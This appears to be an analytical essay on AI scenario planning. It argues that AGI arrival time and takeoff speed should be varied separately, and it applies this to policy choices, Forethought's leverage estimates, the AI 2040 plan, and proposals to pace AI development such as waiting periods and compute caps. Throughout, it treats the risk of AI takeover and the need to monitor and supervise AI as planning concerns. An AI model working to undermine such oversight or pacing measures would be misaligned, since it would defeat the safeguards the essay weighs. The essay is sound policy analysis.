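Separating arrival time from takeoff speed is worth the extra scenarios only if it changes what somebody would do, as it can in this hypothetical case. At the end of 2026, a government is considering two measures. One is a programme to train inspectors for AI companies, which takes five years and must finish before AGI arrives. The other is a licensing law, which must be in force before superintelligence exists. The legislature won't take up the law until AGI is evident, and passing it then takes 18 months. AGI is either 3 or 12 years away, and takeoff lasts either 6 months or 4 years.

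| Combination | AGI | Superintelligence | Inspector training | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | End of 2029 | Mid-2030 | Fails | Fails |
| Early and slow | End of 2029 | End of 2033 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Late and fast | End of 2038 | Mid-2039 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Late and slow | End of 2038 | End of 2042 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The success of the training depends only on arrival time, and the success of the law depends only on takeoff speed. Suppose the government's scenario set contains just "early and fast" and "late and slow", as it might if a single pace variable determined both arrival time and takeoff speed. Both measures would then fail in one scenario and succeed in the other, so readers couldn't tell from the set which was more worthwhile.

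If the government can afford only one, it should compare the chance that AGI is late with the chance that takeoff is slow. Both measures work if AGI is late and takeoff slow, and neither works if AGI is early and takeoff fast, so those futures cancel out:

advantage of training over the law = P(late and fast) − P(early and slow)

The choice between the training and the law depends entirely on the two combinations missing from the set. In the earlier common-cause example, "late and fast" had a probability of 27% and "early and slow" 13%. With those probabilities, the training succeeds 62% of the time and the law 48%. A planner who knew only the other two combinations, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, would give both measures a 58% chance of success.

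A designer who knows which measures readers are considering can set the cut-offs at those measures' deadlines, which in this example are the end of 2031 for arrival and 18 months for takeoff. With the grid's present cut-offs, a takeoff of 14 months counts as slow even though the law would come too late, and AGI in mid-2031 counts as late even though the inspectors would still be in training.

The early and fast story by itself exposes both failures, and redesigning the measures is often the right response. Officials could spend two years drafting the law in advance, so that the legislature needs only four months to pass it. The law would then work in all four combinations. But if inspectors need five years of training, no redesign will have them ready in three, and the government still has to decide whether to pay for training that helps only if AGI is late.

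### Who will do the safety work

Takeoff speed also affects what researchers should work on. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Buck Shlegeris, 2022) describes very different jobs for AI safety researchers under fast and slow takeoff. If takeoff is fast, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research on alignment (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend). They can work like researchers in any normal field, picking a technical problem they want solved and trying to solve it.

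If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear first in AI too weak to threaten anyone's survival, and companies will assign many people to them. The minority worried about that threat then does better to look for problems those people will neglect. To choose a project, they have to guess which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

Shlegeris's example is a group of techniques for supervising AI, such as using existing systems to help people evaluate a new one, or having systems debate each other. Shlegeris came to think that developers would adopt simple versions of these without prompting from specialists. Specialists had added a careful analysis of how far such techniques could go.

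Shlegeris's "slow takeoff" mostly concerns the years before AGI, when AI is already a big deal but not yet general. The grid used here measures takeoff from AGI onward, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. Much of the slow picture has already come true, and takeoff could still be fast. Awareness of the danger, for example, has spread beyond a few outsiders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that in mid-2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

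The length of takeoff after AGI still matters for problems that don't appear in weaker systems. In a four-year takeoff, company researchers could notice such a problem, argue about it and assign people to it, but in a six-month takeoff they would mostly have to rely on work done beforehand.

### Three arrival dates with takeoff speeds attached

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its writers set aside how likely each date is. They wanted to know in which future a given amount of work or money would do the most good, which they call leverage. They distinguish two kinds of impact:

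takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power. Two of the writers, Mia and Will, therefore estimated the chances of avoiding several other failures, including extreme concentration of power, war and engineered pandemics, and multiplied them to get a value for the future. That value was higher for 2035 than for 2027, by 29% on Mia's figures and 54% on Will's, and higher for 2035 than for 2045, by 93% and 58%. (Mia's published figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the stated 0.14, which would cut the 93% to about 75%.) The factor that lowered the value most was power concentration for 2027 and the growing influence of authoritarian governments for 2045.

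By these estimates, people who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 should focus on a 2027 arrival only if they could reduce the risk by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because money takes time to spend well. It advises people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover to focus on AI arriving in ten or more years.

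The comparison varies takeoff speed as well as arrival time, because Forethought assumes that takeoff is probably slower when AGI comes later. One reason is the common-cause argument that harder progress both delays AGI and lengthens takeoff. The other concerns the feedback loops in which AI speeds up its own development by improving software, chip design or chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops first, so that later takeoffs depend more on chip production, which is slow. This second reason seems weaker. Late AGI could still improve its own software, so a late takeoff would depend on chip production mainly if the software loop turned out to be weak. If AGI was late because researchers had to find a missing idea, all the loops might start at about the same time.

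The assumption supports many of the note's other arguments. Slower takeoff gives institutions more warning, makes coups less likely and lets developers use weaker, trusted AI to supervise stronger AI. It also gives funders more time to hire human-level AI researchers, and they could hire far more of these than human researchers.

For 2035, Mia estimated a 55% chance that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and a 10% risk of a coup if it did. Mia gave China a 30% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme power concentration in that case. Together, these estimates leave about an 80% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2027, Mia put the American coup risk at 22%, partly because takeoff would be faster.

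If takeoff in 2035 is just as fast and the coup risk is also 22%, the 80% falls to 73%. Mia and Will also thought a rapid takeoff would concentrate power among fewer people and make it less likely that anyone in charge had good values, so a harsher test uses Mia's 2027 figure for values too.

| Assumption about 2035 | Value of the future compared with 2027 |
|---|---|
| Mia's own estimates | About 30% higher |
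| Coup risk as high as in 2027 | About 19% higher |
| Coup risk and values both as in 2027 | About 4% higher |

These adjustments probably go too far, since society would also have had eight more years to prepare. Still, much of the advantage of 2035 could come from the assumed takeoff rather than the date. The writers warn that a different date could have come out ahead if they had made their estimates on another day.

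The effect on takeover work is less clear. A fast takeoff in 2035 would lower the value of preventing a takeover but leave more takeover risk to reduce. Funders would lose one reason to prefer 2035, the long period for hiring AI researchers, but would still have more time to build organisations. The advice to people working on trajectory impact would still apply, but less strongly. It relies on a takeover being less likely when AGI comes later, partly because of extra knowledge and a larger safety field, which would also exist if takeoff in 2035 were fast.

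Forethought has no separate scenario for early arrival with slow takeoff. In its 2027 scenario, there is little time to use AI labour before superintelligence. If takeoff lasted four years instead, a funder could reasonably save money to pay for AIs to do research after AGI. The case for saving money for that purpose therefore depends on a slow takeoff, whatever the arrival date.

Forethought also lists strategies that suit particular dates. Detailed plans built on existing techniques are worth most if AGI is close. Outreach to students, support for politicians in junior offices and a safety research community in China all take years to pay off. Adding takeoff speed to that list gives roughly the following:

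| Combination | Who can do the work | What pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | People who already know the field | Plans that use existing techniques, and rules in force before AGI |
| Early and slow | The same people at first, then many company staff and AI researchers | Money kept for AI labour, and preparation for lawmaking after AGI |
| Late and fast | A larger field with a decade of training, but little help from AI after AGI | Outreach and basic research now, and rules in force before AGI |
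| Late and slow | A larger field, then AI researchers as well | Outreach now and AI labour later |

Student outreach depends on a late arrival and money for AI labour on a slow takeoff. A planner who saw only the top and bottom rows might miss this difference and conclude that the two belong together.

### Where a delay falls

Most proposals to slow AI down aim to postpone superintelligence, but the delay can come before AGI, after it or both. In the early and fast future, AGI comes in three years and takeoff lasts six months. If a policy postpones superintelligence by one year and the whole year falls before AGI, it helps neither measure, because the inspectors have four years but need five, and there are still only six months to pass the law. If the year falls after AGI, takeoff lasts 18 months and the law passes just in time.

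Lifland, Halstead and colleagues define pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Under this definition, pacing changes the arrival date if the level is AGI and lengthens the takeoff if the level lies between AGI and superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, does some of each. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, and the project doesn't expect events to go that way. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project says in its announcement that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

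In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train better AI under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant people and use that AI, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. AI advances beyond that level only around 2040, once people are very confident that it is aligned.

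The stop in the mid-2030s is a way to lengthen takeoff. In Axios' *First look*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, says development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If takeoff is measured from AGI, part of the ten-year delay comes before arrival and part after. More of the delay counts as takeoff if the starting point is an earlier milestone such as the Automated Coder, which AI might reach before the deal.

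The plan's supporters also see dangers in going too slowly. International agreements tend to collapse; the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The writers assume inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimate that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to produce its own intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. A takeoff of five or ten years might therefore be safer than one of fifty.

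*AI 2040* also depends on arrival time, because negotiators need time to make the deal and engineers need one or two years to prepare the inspection technology. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. They now expect AI to fully automate that research in 2027 unless developers slow down, so a deal in 2029 could come after superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate. The pause would delay arrival, giving governments time to agree on a longer takeoff.

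### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Lifland was responding to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants development to slow down but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that includes speed limits on self-improvement, and Anthropic has taken some first steps on its own.

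One is a delay in pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

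According to Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the training run can use what researchers learn. The delay happens once, before AI research is fully automated, so it mainly affects arrival time, and only by a very small amount. If a rival reaches the milestone first, the delay might not change the arrival date at all. The six weeks could still be useful for security, which was the delay's stated purpose.

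Anthropic's other step acts on the feedback loop. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days, at least at first. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept it up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

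Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's latest takeoff model and estimated that a 14-day wait before using each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

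Combining the estimates, with full automation of AI research as the arrival milestone, shows roughly where each delay falls:

| Measure | Delay before arrival | Extra length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities | No separate estimate |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| 60-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months | About 2 months |
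| *AI 2040* | Possibly years, depending on the ceiling | Several years |

The takeoff figures for the waits are approximate because each is the difference between two model results. The waits divide their effect fairly evenly between arrival time and takeoff speed because they slow every round of AI helping to build better AI, both before and after full automation. Even the 60-day wait would not save the licensing law in the worked example, since it would lengthen a six-month takeoff to only about eight months. Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks, but Gould and Bostock conclude that this proposal wouldn't provide that much time.

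A limit on computing power could have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let independent auditors check, and then shift most of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Because the cap would start so soon, much of the delay would come before arrival. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to set up something more lasting, such as the plan in *AI 2040*.

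OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Whether this delays arrival or lengthens takeoff depends on where developers set the limit, and nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to AGI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they would welcome such limits but prefer other methods, because developers could game the measure. Pachocki also acknowledges that the limits would miss progress made after pretraining.

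### When one variable is enough

Some measures help in all four combinations. Forethought's example is research to prepare for AGI arriving early, which also builds a community that can work on other problems if AGI arrives late. Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies are also plausible examples. Lifland supports all of them despite disagreeing with Amodei about much else.

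For many of these measures, extra time does no harm, so any such measure that works with early arrival and fast takeoff will also work in the other three combinations. Planners who want only measures of this kind can test them against that one scenario, which a set with a single pace variable normally includes. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends testing policies against a range of futures to find resilient ones, and for these measures the range can be quite narrow.

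Extra time harms some plans, however. An agreement between rivals can collapse before a long takeoff ends. Forethought notes that investing in today's leading AI companies looks better if AGI comes soon, because a later arrival leaves more time for a crash or for competitors to overtake them. Such plans can work when AGI arrives early and takeoff is fast but fail in other combinations.

A single variable also suits people who only need to know what AI will be able to do on a given date, such as a department deciding which software skills its staff will need in 2030. The Government Office for Science built its 2030 scenario set for roughly this purpose.

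Other plans depend only on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose strengthening a power grid takes six years and must be finished before superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence is 3.5 years away in the early and fast future and 7, 12.5 and 16 years away in the others, so the work finishes too late only in the first. The split between the wait for AGI and the takeoff doesn't matter for such a plan, so a scenario set that varied only the date of superintelligence would be enough.

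People who are nearly certain of one variable may also need to vary only the other. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view that AI will probably automate its own research in 2027 has little reason to write detailed stories about arrival in the 2040s. They could fix the arrival date and vary only takeoff speed, comparing a takeoff of six months with one of four years. Late arrival would matter to them mainly as a possible result of governments and companies slowing down.

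Before adding stories, a designer can write down how long each measure takes and whether it has to finish before AGI or can start only afterwards. If all the measures have the same deadline, one variable is enough. The government in the worked example had one measure of each kind, and it couldn't use its set of two stories to choose.
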